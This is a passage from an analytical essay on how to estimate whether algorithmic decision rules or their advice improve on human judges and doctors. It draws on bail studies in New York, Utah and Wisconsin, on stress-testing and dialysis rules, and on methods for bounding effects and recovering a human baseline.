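If the algorithm and the strict judges each release 800 people, the algorithm leads to 14 fewer missed court dates. Alternatively, it can jail 40 fewer people than the strict judges with the same number of missed court dates, 144.

### The New York estimates

Kleinberg and colleagues had records of 758,027 defendants whom New York City judges released or jailed between 2008 and 2013. They set aside about 203,000 cases for a final test and worked with the rest. Their algorithm combined many small decision trees to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. It used the current charge, the criminal record and age, but no other demographic facts. The paper calls failure to appear "crime" for short, so its results for "crime" refer to missed court appearances.

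Stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Starting from the defendants the lenient judges released, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more. Jailing the full 13.0 points more would have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%. By these figures, the algorithm would have had about 17% fewer missed court dates than the stricter judges while jailing the same number of defendants.

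The stricter judges did worse because the additional defendants they detained came from the whole range of predicted risk, not only from the top. Judges in general seemed to treat many high-risk defendants as low-risk. They released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

The study's best-known figures come from a different calculation, in which Kleinberg and colleagues simulated letting the algorithm rank every defendant, including those whom the judges had jailed. They estimated that this could reduce "crime" by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more "crime". This required estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which they did using released defendants with similar records. They also tested what would happen if the jailed defendants were riskier than released defendants with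 similar records, an approach related to the sensitivity bounds described earlier. Unlike the contraction result, these estimates still depend on an assumption about behaviour that nobody observed.

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether what judges see in court improves their decisions. They trained a model to predict each judge's decision from the records alone. A rule that released the defendants with the highest predicted chance of release did better than the judges themselves. If the judges' impressions from court had been useful on the whole, leaving them out should have made the results worse. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that these impressions added more noise than information. This result is an average over many judges, though, and some of them may read defendants well.

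### What contraction leaves open

Near-random assignment of cases to judges is enough to justify the literal comparison between strict judges and lenient judges whose releases the algorithm then cuts back. Kleinberg and colleagues made this assumption more plausible by comparing judges who worked in the same borough, in the same month and on the same day of the week. The assumption would fail if, for example, the court sent its serious cases to judges known to be strict.

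To credit the algorithm with the difference, we also have to assume that lenient and strict judges use hidden information about equally well. Suppose instead that the lenient judges in the example are unusually good at choosing the first 100 people to jail, and that if the strict judges had also released 900 defendants, 194 would have missed court rather than 180. Jailing another 100 brought the strict judges' number down to 144, so their additional detentions prevented 50 missed court dates, as many as the algorithm's. The algorithm would then rank defendants no better than the strict judges do, and its 14-case advantage would come entirely from the lenient judges' skill. We couldn't detect this from the records, because they would look the same as if the algorithm were better.

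Contraction also cannot determine how an algorithm that decides every case alone would perform, because it can only simulate jailing more of the people whom the lenient judges released. Suppose the algorithm would release 40 of the 100 people whom those judges jailed. To keep 800 people free, it would have to jail 140 of the 900 people they released, instead of 100. If 12 of the 40 extra people it jailed had missed court, 118 missed court dates would remain among the defendants whose behaviour we know. The 40 newly released people could add anywhere from 0 to 40, so the total could be anywhere from 118 to 158.

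The total is therefore between 118 and 158, compared with 144 for the strict judges. The algorithm alone would do worse than the strict judges if more than 26 of those 40 people missed court. That would be a very high rate for people with low predicted risk, but even lenient judges chose to jail these people.

Researchers sometimes try to close this gap by extrapolating from differences between judges. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average misconduct risk of white and Black defendants, including those in jail. They found that two-thirds of the difference in release rates between the two groups in New York City was due to the disparate impact of judges' decisions rather than to the groups' misconduct risk.

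In the example, missed court dates rise from 144 to 180 as releases rise from 800 to 900. A straight line through these points gives 216 if everyone is released. The true number could be as high as 280 if even lenient judges could tell that the last 100 people would never come back. Extrapolation is safer when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then extends only a short way. Even a correct total would give only the average for the 100 people in jail, and the 40 the algorithm would select for release may differ from that average.

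### When judges want something else

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that it was worth taking. In its report on the New York data, the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) mentions judges who are more lenient towards younger defendants or those with unusual family circumstances. Jailing a 19-year-old with a baby at home may prevent a missed court date and still do more harm than good. The analyst scores both the algorithm and the judges on the single aim the algorithm was built for, and the judges lose partly because they were pursuing other aims as well. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted-payoff bias.

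Kleinberg and colleagues reply in part that New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. But judges may consider other things anyway, so the researchers repeated the comparison with other outcomes. Letting the algorithm choose whom to jail reduced every category of crime they measured, including violent crime. They also found that an algorithm could reduce crime while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. Concern about violence or racial disparity therefore doesn't explain why the judges did worse.

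The reply is convincing for aims that researchers can measure. It can't account for judges being lenient towards parents if the records don't show who has children. It also doesn't allow for judges who disagree about how bad it is to jail someone, because the analysis pools their decisions.

### Testing judges without knowing what they want

Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks the more modest question of whether any reasonable preferences, combined with accurate beliefs and any amount of hidden information, could explain a particular judge's decisions in the same court system. If none could, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

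The test starts from how a consistent judge would behave. She weighs the cost of jailing someone who would have returned to court against the cost of releasing someone who won't. This gives her a threshold, and she releases defendants whose risk, judged from everything she sees, is below it. If her beliefs are accurate, the share of people who miss court can't be above the threshold in any group she releases, or below it in any group she jails. So for every pair of groups x and x′ to which she applies the same threshold,

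μ₁(x) ≤ μ̄₀(x′)

Here μ₁(x) is the share of released defendants with recorded facts x who missed court, and μ̄₀(x′) is the largest possible share of jailed defendants with recorded facts x′ who would have missed court if released.

We can calculate that largest share from other judges' records. For example, the judge we are testing might see 100 defendants with short criminal records and release 60, of whom 6 miss court. A lenient colleague sees 100 similar defendants and releases 95, of whom 10 miss court. Even if the 5 he jailed would all have missed court, at most 15 in 100 such defendants would miss court if all were released. Six of those 15 are among the defendants our judge released, so at most 9 of the 40 she jailed would have missed court, or 22.5%.

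Now suppose she releases half of the defendants with long records, and 40% of those miss court. The people with short records she jails would miss court at most 22.5% of the time. If she released some of them and jailed the same number of defendants with long records instead, fewer people would miss court and no more would be in jail. She can't justify her choices by what she saw in the courtroom, because if the 40 people with short records had been high-risk, more of them would have been likely to miss court than the colleague's results allow.

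The judge could still defend her decisions by saying that she cares about some other difference between the groups. If the defendants with long records are also older and in poor health, she may simply be more reluctant to jail them. The analyst therefore has to state in advance which characteristics may affect the judge's preferences, and compare only defendants who are alike in those characteristics. The analyst assumes that the others, such as a history of missed court dates, affect only her beliefs about risk. Rambachan suggests justifying this choice by earlier research or by what the law allows judges to consider, or showing how the results change under different choices.

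He proves that some such restriction is unavoidable. If every recorded characteristic may affect a judge's preferences, her decisions can be rationalized as long as the data are consistent with her having useful hidden information. Restricting her preferences isn't enough, because without informative limits on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, we can always suppose that she foresaw every outcome perfectly. The lenient colleague matters because if all judges jailed the same people, we could never show from the records that any of them had made a mistake.

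Rambachan's test lets judges differ much more than contraction does. He points out that the pooled comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues supports conclusions about judges' decision-making only if preferences are the same across judges and defendants, and hidden information doesn't vary from judge to judge. His test examines each judge separately and lets both vary, but it requires a very large number of comparisons. With two racial groups, ten levels of risk and five groups of judges, there are already 2 × 10² × 4 = 800 inequalities to check for each judge, many of them based on few cases.

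He estimates that at least 20% of the judges in New York City made systematic prediction mistakes about defendants' risk of missing court. The figure is a lower bound, because a judge can make mistakes that the test can't distinguish from unusual preferences. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. These judges underreacted to the records, treating the safest and the riskiest defendants as more alike than they were.

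Those results suggest using an algorithm only for cases at the two extremes, and only in place of the judges who got them wrong. Rambachan scores decisions by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, and assumes the worst about what the data leave unknown. On this measure, the partial replacement did at least as well as current decisions and up to 20% better. In the version published in 2024, Rambachan again concludes that replacing judges where they make systematic mistakes improves on the status quo.

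Replacing these judges in all of their cases could, in the worst case, produce results up to 25% worse than their own decisions, depending on how heavily one weighs detention against missed court dates. This is consistent with the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated, because it describes the worst case rather than the most likely one. But it shows that the argument for full automation relies heavily on assumptions about defendants whom nobody released. The argument for intervening at the extremes is much stronger.

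### The same idea in an emergency department

Doctors in emergency departments face a similar choice when they decide whether to give a patient a stress test for a possible heart attack. The test can reveal a blocked artery, but it is costly, and nobody knows what it would have shown in patients who didn't get one. In research that Rambachan draws on, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that staffing makes doctors more likely to test on some days of the week than on others. The day a patient arrives plays the same role as the judge a defendant happens to see.

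The researchers found that doctors tested many patients who were predicted from their records to be at low risk, and failed to test others predicted to be at high risk. A doctor who wants to save money will test fewer people, and one who fears lawsuits will test more, but neither motive easily explains testing low-risk patients while leaving high-risk ones untested. The researchers could also see whether untested patients later had heart attacks or died, while bail records contain no comparable outcome for people in jail.

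The day of the week is probably a less convincing instrument than the judge's leniency. It raises the same doubt as bed occupancy, because a hospital that does fewer stress tests on Sundays may also have fewer specialists on duty. Apart from the release decision itself, a judge's leniency has fewer obvious ways to affect whether someone comes back to court, although judges who release more people may also set different release conditions.

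### Recording what the judge saw

Another approach is to find a court where researchers can see all the important information the judges had. *Triage Score* (Imai and colleagues, 2026) studies first bail decisions in four Utah counties, using data from a trial that randomized whether judges saw an algorithm's advice. The judges decided without a hearing and never met the defendant or heard from a lawyer. They read the charges, an officer's sworn account of the arrest and whatever criminal history they looked up online, and the researchers obtained these materials too.

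The officer's account is a paragraph or two of prose, so Imai and colleagues used a language model to turn each account into numbers and adjusted for those. Because the data then include everything the judge saw, they can reasonably assume no unmeasured confounding and don't have to rely on differences between judges. They can also evaluate rules that release more people, not just rules that jail more, provided that judges sometimes released similar defendants. The drawback is that these judges held no hearing, and most of the interesting disputes about human judgement concern what judges learn from one.

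The Utah data also cast doubt on the convenient assumption that Y is 0 for everyone a judge doesn't simply release. Judges deciding without the algorithm's advice required cash bail from some defendants whom it would have released, and 14.0% of these defendants were arrested for a new offence within two years. Some had presumably paid bail and gone home, and others got out later. Imai and colleagues allow for the possibility that cash bail prevents a new arrest in some people and causes one in others, for instance because they lose their jobs after a few weeks in jail.

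Contraction misses such effects if it counts only what happens before trial. An algorithm that jails as many people as a strict judge could lead to fewer missed court dates but more crime over the following years, if it jails more of the people whom jail makes more likely to commit crimes later.

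## Does the estimated advantage survive when people may ignore the advice?

The Utah judges saw an algorithm's recommendation in some cases, but they still made every decision themselves. In most institutions that use decision software, the software likewise only gives advice, which a doctor, judge or caseworker is free to ignore. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three systems: humans deciding alone, humans deciding with AI advice, and the AI deciding alone. An emulated trial usually compares humans alone with the AI alone. A hospital that plans to show its doctors a recommendation needs to compare humans alone with humans who have advice, but its old records contain no decisions made with advice.

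### The effect of advice that people sometimes follow

Grolleau and colleagues fill this gap with one more quantity, s(X), the probability that a doctor follows the advice for a patient with recorded facts X. If she follows it, the patient gets what the rule recommends, r(X). Otherwise she decides as she would have without the advice, and treats with probability π(X). The share of such patients who get the treatment is now

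s(X) r(X) + (1 − s(X)) π(X)

This differs from the old share, π(X), by s(X)(r(X) − π(X)). Multiplying by the treatment's effect τ(X) and averaging over all patients gives the average implementation effect:

E[s(X) × (r(X) − π(X)) × τ(X)]

If doctors always follow the advice, s(X) is 1 and this equals the average rule effect. If they follow it only sometimes, the remainder is the maximal implementation gain, the further change in the average outcome if doctors moved from partial to full use:

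E[(1 − s(X)) × (r(X) − π(X)) × τ(X)]

For a new rule, analysts can estimate π and τ from the records, but not s, because nobody has yet received the rule's advice. Grolleau and colleagues suggest calculating the effect under several plausible versions of s. In the simplest version, doctors follow the advice at random, with the same probability for every patient. The next table applies this version to their imaginary disease, for which treatment helps middle-aged people and harms older people. The entries are changes in the proportion of patients who die within ten years.

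| | Doctors mostly treated younger patients | Doctors mostly treated older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rule decides every case | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| Doctors follow it two-thirds of the time | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| Doctors follow it one-third of the time | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Partial use also makes a benefit harder to detect. Grolleau and colleagues evaluated a rule that uses six facts about a patient to decide whether to recommend early dialysis, and estimated that it would change 60-day mortality by −2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6 to +1). If doctors followed the rule for a random half of patients, the effect would be −1 point, and a trial would need about four times as many patients to detect it.

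### Which patients doctors follow it for

Doctors probably don't ignore advice at random. In another scheme, they resist it more when it is further from their usual practice:

s(X) = (1 − |r(X) − π(X)|)^k

Doctors always follow the advice when k = 0, and when k = 1 they follow it as often as their own decisions already agreed with it. Larger values of k mean more resistance. Grolleau and colleagues also consider doctors who follow the advice only when the confidence interval for the treatment's effect on that kind of patient excludes zero, so the software must display the interval.

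We can try all of these on the log of 1,000 patients, where the rule treats only high-risk patients and has an estimated effect of −3.4 points.

| How doctors use the advice | Followed, high risk | Followed, low risk | Effect on mortality, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow it | 100% | 100% | −3.4 |
| Follow it at random half the time | 50% | 50% | −1.7 |
| Follow it as often as they already agreed (k = 1) | 25% | 67% | −1.0 |
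| Resist more strongly (k = 2) | 6% | 44% | −0.4 |
| Follow it only if the interval excludes zero | 100% | 0% | −3.0 |

Doctors who follow the advice at random half the time and doctors with k = 1 both follow it for half of all patients, but the benefit is 1.7 points for the first group and 1.0 for the second. Most of the rule's benefit comes from treating high-risk patients, whom the doctors seldom treated, and doctors with k = 1 are most likely to ignore the advice for those patients.

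The 3.0-point benefit in the last row depends on which effect measure doctors see. For high-risk patients, the interval for the difference in mortality runs from −19.4 to −0.6 points, which only just excludes zero. The interval for the risk ratio from the same data runs from 0.43 to 1.02, which just includes 1, or no effect. If doctors saw the risk ratio, they would ignore the advice for everyone, and the benefit would be zero.

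A hospital that checks how often treatment matches the advice will overestimate the benefit, because doctors and the rule already agreed on 50% of patients before the advice. If doctors follow the advice at random half the time, agreement rises to 75%, but the hospital gains 50% of the possible benefit. With k = 1, agreement is nearly as high, at 71%, but the hospital gains only 30% of the possible benefit.

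The formula also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded facts, whether a doctor follows the advice is unrelated to what she would have done without it. This assumption is easy to get wrong because Grolleau and colleagues count a doctor as following the rule whenever she consults it and gives the treatment it recommends, even if she had already decided to give it. If doctors read every recommendation but never change their minds, they will count as following the advice for the 25% of high-risk patients they would have treated anyway and the 67% of low-risk patients they would have left untreated. These are the rates for k = 1, so the formula gives a benefit of 1.0 point even though the advice did not change any patient's treatment.

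### When advice does more than change the treatment

Grolleau and colleagues assume that advice affects the outcome only by changing which treatment the patient gets (an exclusion restriction). But an alert may also bring a doctor to the bedside, where she notices an infection unrelated to the recommendation. Reading recommendations takes time that doctors would otherwise spend on patients. With k = 1, ten extra deaths per thousand patients from slower care would cancel the whole benefit. A patient who learns that software chose her drug may also trust the drug less and stop taking it.

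Doctors' own trust in the software is easier to account for, since it mainly changes how often they follow the advice. But s(X) may then change over time, and a value that was right in the first month may be far too high after the software makes a few conspicuous mistakes.

Records from before the advice existed contain no information about any of these effects. A trial that randomizes whether doctors see the advice measures their combined effect, because the difference in outcomes between the two groups includes all of them.

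### How overrides can make advice better than the rule

Even if the exclusion restriction holds, doctors may override the advice because they know something the records leave out. In the version of the log described earlier, treatment harms frail high-risk patients and helps the others, and only the doctors can see who is frail. Mortality in that version is 17.4% under the doctors alone and 19.0% under the rule alone.

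Now suppose the doctors see the rule's recommendations and follow them except when a high-risk patient is frail. They treat the 300 high-risk patients who are not frail, of whom 60 die, and leave the 100 frail ones untreated, of whom 30 die. Another 60 untreated low-risk patients die. Mortality is 15.0%, lower than under the doctors alone or the rule alone. The average rule effect on mortality is +1.6 points, the average implementation effect is −2.4, and the maximal implementation gain is +4.0, so making the advice compulsory would cause 40 extra deaths per thousand patients.

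This result depends on doctors choosing correctly which recommendations to override. If they stop looking for frailty because the software recommends treatment, mortality rises to 19.0%. The same rule can therefore help or harm when used as advice, and analysts can't tell which from s(X) and the old records. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding would have to hold for decisions made with the advice as well as for past decisions, and here it fails for both.

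### Randomizing what the judge sees

Researchers can randomize advice even where the law requires a human to decide. Ben-Michael and colleagues did so in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge chose between cash bail, which a defendant must deposit to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

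The researchers had a recommendation for every case, but whether the judge saw it was random. They analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases, and describe the results as an illustration of their method.

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
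| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Seeing the PSA's advice raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%. Without the advice, the judge disagreed with the PSA in about 30% of cases, so the increase is equivalent to changing fewer than one in five of those decisions. The judge required cash bail in 25.6% of cases with the advice and 25.2% without it, so the advice mainly changed which defendants had to pay.

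To judge whether these changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues examined two kinds of error. One is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again. The other is unnecessary bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature bond. We can't observe unnecessary bail directly, but the randomization lets us estimate how much the advice changes it.

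Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without advice, the judge gives 750 of them signature bonds, and 600 of those avoid arrest. With advice, the judge again gives 750 signature bonds, but 610 avoid arrest. Randomization makes the two groups alike, so the number who would avoid arrest on a signature bond is the same in both, apart from chance. With advice, 10 more of these people got signature bonds, so 10 fewer got unnecessary bail. There were also 10 fewer arrests after signature bonds, so the advice prevented 20 errors per thousand defendants. We can calculate this without knowing how many people got unnecessary bail in either group.

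In the actual data, the advice made no significant difference to either kind of error or to their total, and the estimates were fairly precise. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it didn't, and found no sign that the judge was overriding correct recommendations.

The method assumes a version of the exclusion restriction, which says that giving the judge advice affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the PSA, but the assumption would fail if the judge told them and this affected their behaviour. The advice in one case must also not affect decisions in other cases. The same judge decided cases with and without advice, so a judge who learned from the recommendations could have applied that learning to both groups, which would hide a benefit. The researchers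 limited the analysis to first arrests to make this carry-over less likely, and they cite an earlier analysis whose evidence is consistent with no carry-over.

### What if the algorithm had decided alone?

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds on how it would have done. The judge and the PSA disagreed in 284 of the cases without advice. In 195 of them, the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA would have required cash, so we know whether these people were arrested after release. In the other 89, the judge required cash and the PSA would have given a signature bond. The judge was wrong in all 89 if everyone would have avoided arrest on a signature bond, and the PSA would have been wrong in all 89 if no one would have.

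This uncertainty alone allows the difference between their error rates to vary by 19 percentage points. The cases with advice help narrow the range, because the judge required cash against the PSA's recommendation less often in those cases.

The bounds were still narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have required unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judge did. Among non-white defendants, its total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. The two generally showed no clear difference in how often a signature bond led to a new arrest.

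Which system is better depends on how we weigh the two kinds of error. The judge alone was clearly better than the PSA alone when unnecessary bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100. The paper's general conclusion that the PSA is less accurate than the judge is therefore a little too strong, since the overall comparison for new arrests is inconclusive when both errors count equally.

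The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues puts the same threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent arrests. Only 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest, so nearly all the extra bail that the PSA would require counts as unnecessary when judged by that outcome.

The researchers also tested the language model Llama 3 as a replacement for the judge. They gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between cash bail and release and explain its answer. It would have required cash bail unnecessarily substantially more often than the judge did, overall and in every subgroup. This is weak evidence about language models in general because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. The prompt also told it to require cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that, so some of its harshness may reflect where it set the threshold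 rather than how well it ranked defendants.

Finally, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA. The rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores for missing court and for a new arrest, plus a warning of violence. Compared with never showing the PSA, this lowered the estimated error rate by only 1 percentage point.

### The same scores in Utah

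The Utah trial in *Triage Score* used the same PSA scores but a different local formula, and its advice was more lenient than the judges. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the advice, the formula recommended release but the judge required cash bail. With the advice, this share fell to 46.1%, and the share of defendants released without bail rose from about 18% to 24%. In Wisconsin, the algorithm would have been harsher than the judge, so a finding about the PSA in one county may not apply in another.

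The advice made Utah judges more lenient, so its value depends on how harmful we think cash bail is. *Triage Score* finds that the more harm we assume, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges do better with the advice. If we assume little harm, judges can do better without it.

The analysis also penalizes regret, so jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble can count as worse than jailing someone whom bail kept from being arrested. A small penalty for regret generally favours the advice. Larger penalties make less difference, because they also penalize releasing people whom bail would have kept out of trouble.

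The modest change in the Wisconsin judge's decisions seems to be typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in courts and concluded that such tools have so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only slightly, if at all. If advice barely changes decisions, it can't improve outcomes much through those decisions, however good the rule is.

### Bounding the effect of a new model

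Developers update models faster than anyone can run trials of them. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, ask what a trial of one model can tell us about its successor. They consider software that makes a prediction, such as a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, and leaves the decision to a person. Their bounds use four assumptions:

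- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have, which they call counterfactual correctness.
- People trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions help at least as much as those of a less accurate model, and its incorrect ones do at least as much harm.
- A neutral output, such as no alert, leads to the same outcome whichever model produced it.
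- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

Under the assumption about trust, the same prediction for the same patient can have different effects depending on which model makes it. For example, radiologists may ignore a correct warning from a model that flags everyone but act on the same warning from a model that rarely raises false alarms.

Trial data can contradict some of these assumptions. For example, if two models in a trial disagreed about some patients, researchers can compare outcomes among the patients for whom the first model was right and the second wrong. Worse average outcomes under the first model would be evidence against counterfactual correctness. Better outcomes would not prove the assumption, because it applies to every individual and to future models.

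Zhang and colleagues tested the bounds with simulated judges and outcomes, based on data about the Wisconsin defendants. Each model alerts the judge to people with high risk scores. The outcome ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher if the defendant appears in court and slightly lower if the judge requires bail.

| Data available | When the new model gives an alert | Bounds on the average outcome | True value |
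|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of alerts for scores above 3 | Score above 1 | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.726 |
| Trial of alerts for scores above 3 | A new score above 3 | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.728 |
| Only records from before any alerts | Score above 3 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.696 |
| Only records from before any alerts | Score above 1 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.695 |

All four ranges contain the true value, and they are much narrower than those from an earlier method that did not use counterfactual correctness. They are wider when the new model gives more alerts, because the data then contain fewer people in the same situation. The method works best when researchers eventually learn the correct prediction for everyone, which is realistic for many diagnoses but not for bail decisions.

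The bounds have a serious limitation in the last two rows, which use the same kind of data as an emulated trial of a new rule. Suppose 174 of 1,000 patients die under current care, and a new model would correctly flag 60 patients, of whom 24 died, and wrongly flag 40, of whom 2 died. At best, the correct alerts save all 24 and the wrong ones do no harm, so 150 patients die. At worst, the correct alerts save nobody and all 40 wrongly flagged patients die, so 212 die. The range, from 15.0% to 21.2%, includes the current 17.4%, so the bounds don't show whether the model would reduce or increase deaths.

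With records from before deployment alone, these bounds can never show that advice helps or harms, because all four assumptions could hold even if everyone ignored the alerts. But if a trial has shown that people act on an earlier model's correct alerts and that patients benefit, the lower bound for a more accurate successor can exceed the average outcome when no advice is given.

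## What happens to the comparison once the system has shaped the records?

Once a hospital has used a rule for some time, its records contain decisions that doctors made with the rule's advice. Those records no longer show how the doctors would have decided alone, so the average outcome in them is no longer the human baseline.

This is easy to miss because the calculation looks the same as before. Suppose the doctors in the invented log of 1,000 patients have had the rule's advice for a year and have followed it in a random half of cases. The patients are similar to those in the original log, and treatment has the same effects.

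| | Before the advice | With the advice | If the rule decided every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients treated | 100 of 400 | 250 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Low-risk patients treated | 200 of 600 | 100 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| Mortality | 17.4% | 15.7% | 14.0% |

An analyst who uses the new records estimates the rule's average at 14.0%, subtracts the recorded 15.7% and gets −1.7 points. This correctly estimates the gain from moving to full use (the maximal implementation gain), but it is only half of the average rule effect of −3.4 points. The more closely doctors follow the rule, the closer the estimated gain gets to zero. If they followed it almost always, the analyst might conclude that the rule has no effect, even though it prevents 34 deaths per thousand patients.

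Grolleau and colleagues show that estimating the gain from fuller use of the rule requires only the usual assumptions and formulas. Estimating the gain over humans alone also requires π₀(X), the probability that, without the rule, doctors would have treated a patient.

### Recovering what doctors would have done

If the hospital recorded who followed the rule, analysts could use an adapted form of ordinary weighting. Grolleau and colleagues expect that most hospitals will not have recorded it, so they treat it as a hidden variable. The treatment rate in the new records is then a mixture:

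π(X) = s(X) r(X) + (1 − s(X)) π₀(X)

As before, s(X) is the probability that the doctor follows the rule, and r(X) is the rule's recommendation. We know r and can estimate π from the records, but we don't know s or π₀.

In the invented log, this gives one equation with two unknowns for each risk group. Doctors now treat 62.5% of high-risk patients. They may follow the advice half the time and otherwise treat 25%, or ignore the advice and treat 62.5%. Across all combinations that fit the records, mortality without the advice could be anywhere from 15.7% to 19.2%.

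Grolleau and colleagues get a single answer by assuming that s and π₀ change smoothly with the recorded facts, while the rule's recommendation jumps at a cutoff. Suppose a rule recommends treatment for scores above some cutoff, and doctors treat 20% of patients just below it and 60% just above. Below the cutoff, patients get the treatment only if the doctor independently chooses it, so (1 − s)π₀ = 0.2. Above it, s + (1 − s)π₀ = 0.6. If s and π₀ are nearly the same on both sides, then s = 0.4 and π₀ = 0.2/0.6, or about 33%.

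Further from the cutoff, the answer depends on the assumed shape of the curves. Grolleau and colleagues prove that the mixture has only one solution if the recorded facts are continuous, the rule recommends each action over a whole range of those facts, and s and π₀ are both logistic (S-shaped) functions of them. The proof relies on extending a curve from patients for whom the rule recommends no treatment to patients for whom it recommends treatment. If the real curve has a different shape for the second group, the estimated baseline will be wrong.

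They fit the two curves with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each patient's doctor followed the rule. This is zero if the treatment contradicted the rule. If the current guesses are s = 50% and π₀ = 25%, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 80%, for a treated high-risk patient.
2. Refit both curves with these probabilities as weights. The patient in the example counts as 80% of a case where the doctor followed the rule and 20% of an independent decision.

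The algorithm stops when the curves no longer change. In simulations, the estimates were off by at most about 0.1 percentage points on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect 93% to 98% of the time. However, Grolleau and colleagues used the correct models in these simulations and left tests with wrong ones to later work. The intervals were also wide. In one setting, the true average rule effect was −2.6 points, and the typical interval with 2,000 patients was 4.4 points wide.

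They then applied the method to the 3,748 Boston patients with severe kidney injury. The rule was to start dialysis within 24 hours only in patients with an organ failure score above 11.

| Comparison | Change in 60-day mortality, in points |
|---|---|
| Rule decides every case, against no use of the rule | +1.8 (−0.1 to 3.9) |
| Existing partial use, against no use | −2.9 (−3.1 to −2.6) |
| Rule decides every case, against existing partial use | +4.7 (2.7 to 6.8) |

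Grolleau and colleagues conclude that the rule may be poorly designed but that doctors correctly identify the patients who benefit from it. Either enforcing or withdrawing the rule would then cause deaths, so they suggest developing a new one.

I would not rely on this pattern. The analysis assumes that doctors were sometimes following this rule, although the data don't record anyone consulting it. Doctors who give dialysis to sicker patients would often make the same decisions as the rule anyway. The organ failure score takes only whole numbers, so the proof does not strictly cover this case. The interval for existing use is also surprisingly narrow, about an eighth as wide as the interval for fuller use, although both depend on the same estimates of what dialysis does.

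### Other sources of a human baseline

Analysts can avoid the mixture model if they find decisions the software did not influence. Each source of such decisions requires its own assumption.

| Source of the baseline | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Records from before deployment | Patients, other care and record-keeping have not changed, or the analyst can adjust for the changes |
| Sites or staff without the tool | After adjustment, they get the results that users of the tool would get without it |
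| Cases just below the score that triggers an alert | Nothing else changes at that score, and nobody manipulates scores to get or avoid an alert |
| Cases where the software withheld advice at random | The advice given in other cases does not affect these |
| Human decisions recorded before the advice appears | People decide as carefully as they would if no advice were coming |

Using both earlier records and sites that lack the tool weakens the assumptions needed. Suppose mortality falls from 17.4% to 15.7% in a hospital that introduces the tool, and from 16.0% to 15.2% in one that does not. The estimated effect of the tool is the difference between the two changes, −0.9 percentage points. The hospitals can have different patients, but the estimate assumes that mortality would have fallen by the same amount in both without the tool.

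An alert threshold gives a more convincing comparison, since patients who score just above and just below it should be nearly alike. But the comparison measures the effect of alerts only on patients near the threshold. We can learn little from it about the sickest patients, for whom an alert may matter more or may add nothing to what doctors already know.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) point out in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that chatbots and recommendation systems already choose their output partly at random, so each use is a small randomized experiment. To learn from these experiments, developers must log at least one item the system could have shown but did not, and how likely that item was compared with the one it showed. The method works even if hidden facts influenced which items were candidates.

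Their method estimates the effect of showing one kind of content rather than another, so it can provide a baseline of humans deciding alone only if showing nothing is one of the options. Many medical rules also give the same advice every time for the same inputs, so the hospital would have to add randomness, for example by withholding the advice for a random 5% of patients. With 20,000 patients, the baseline group would have 1,000, and the estimate of its mortality would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

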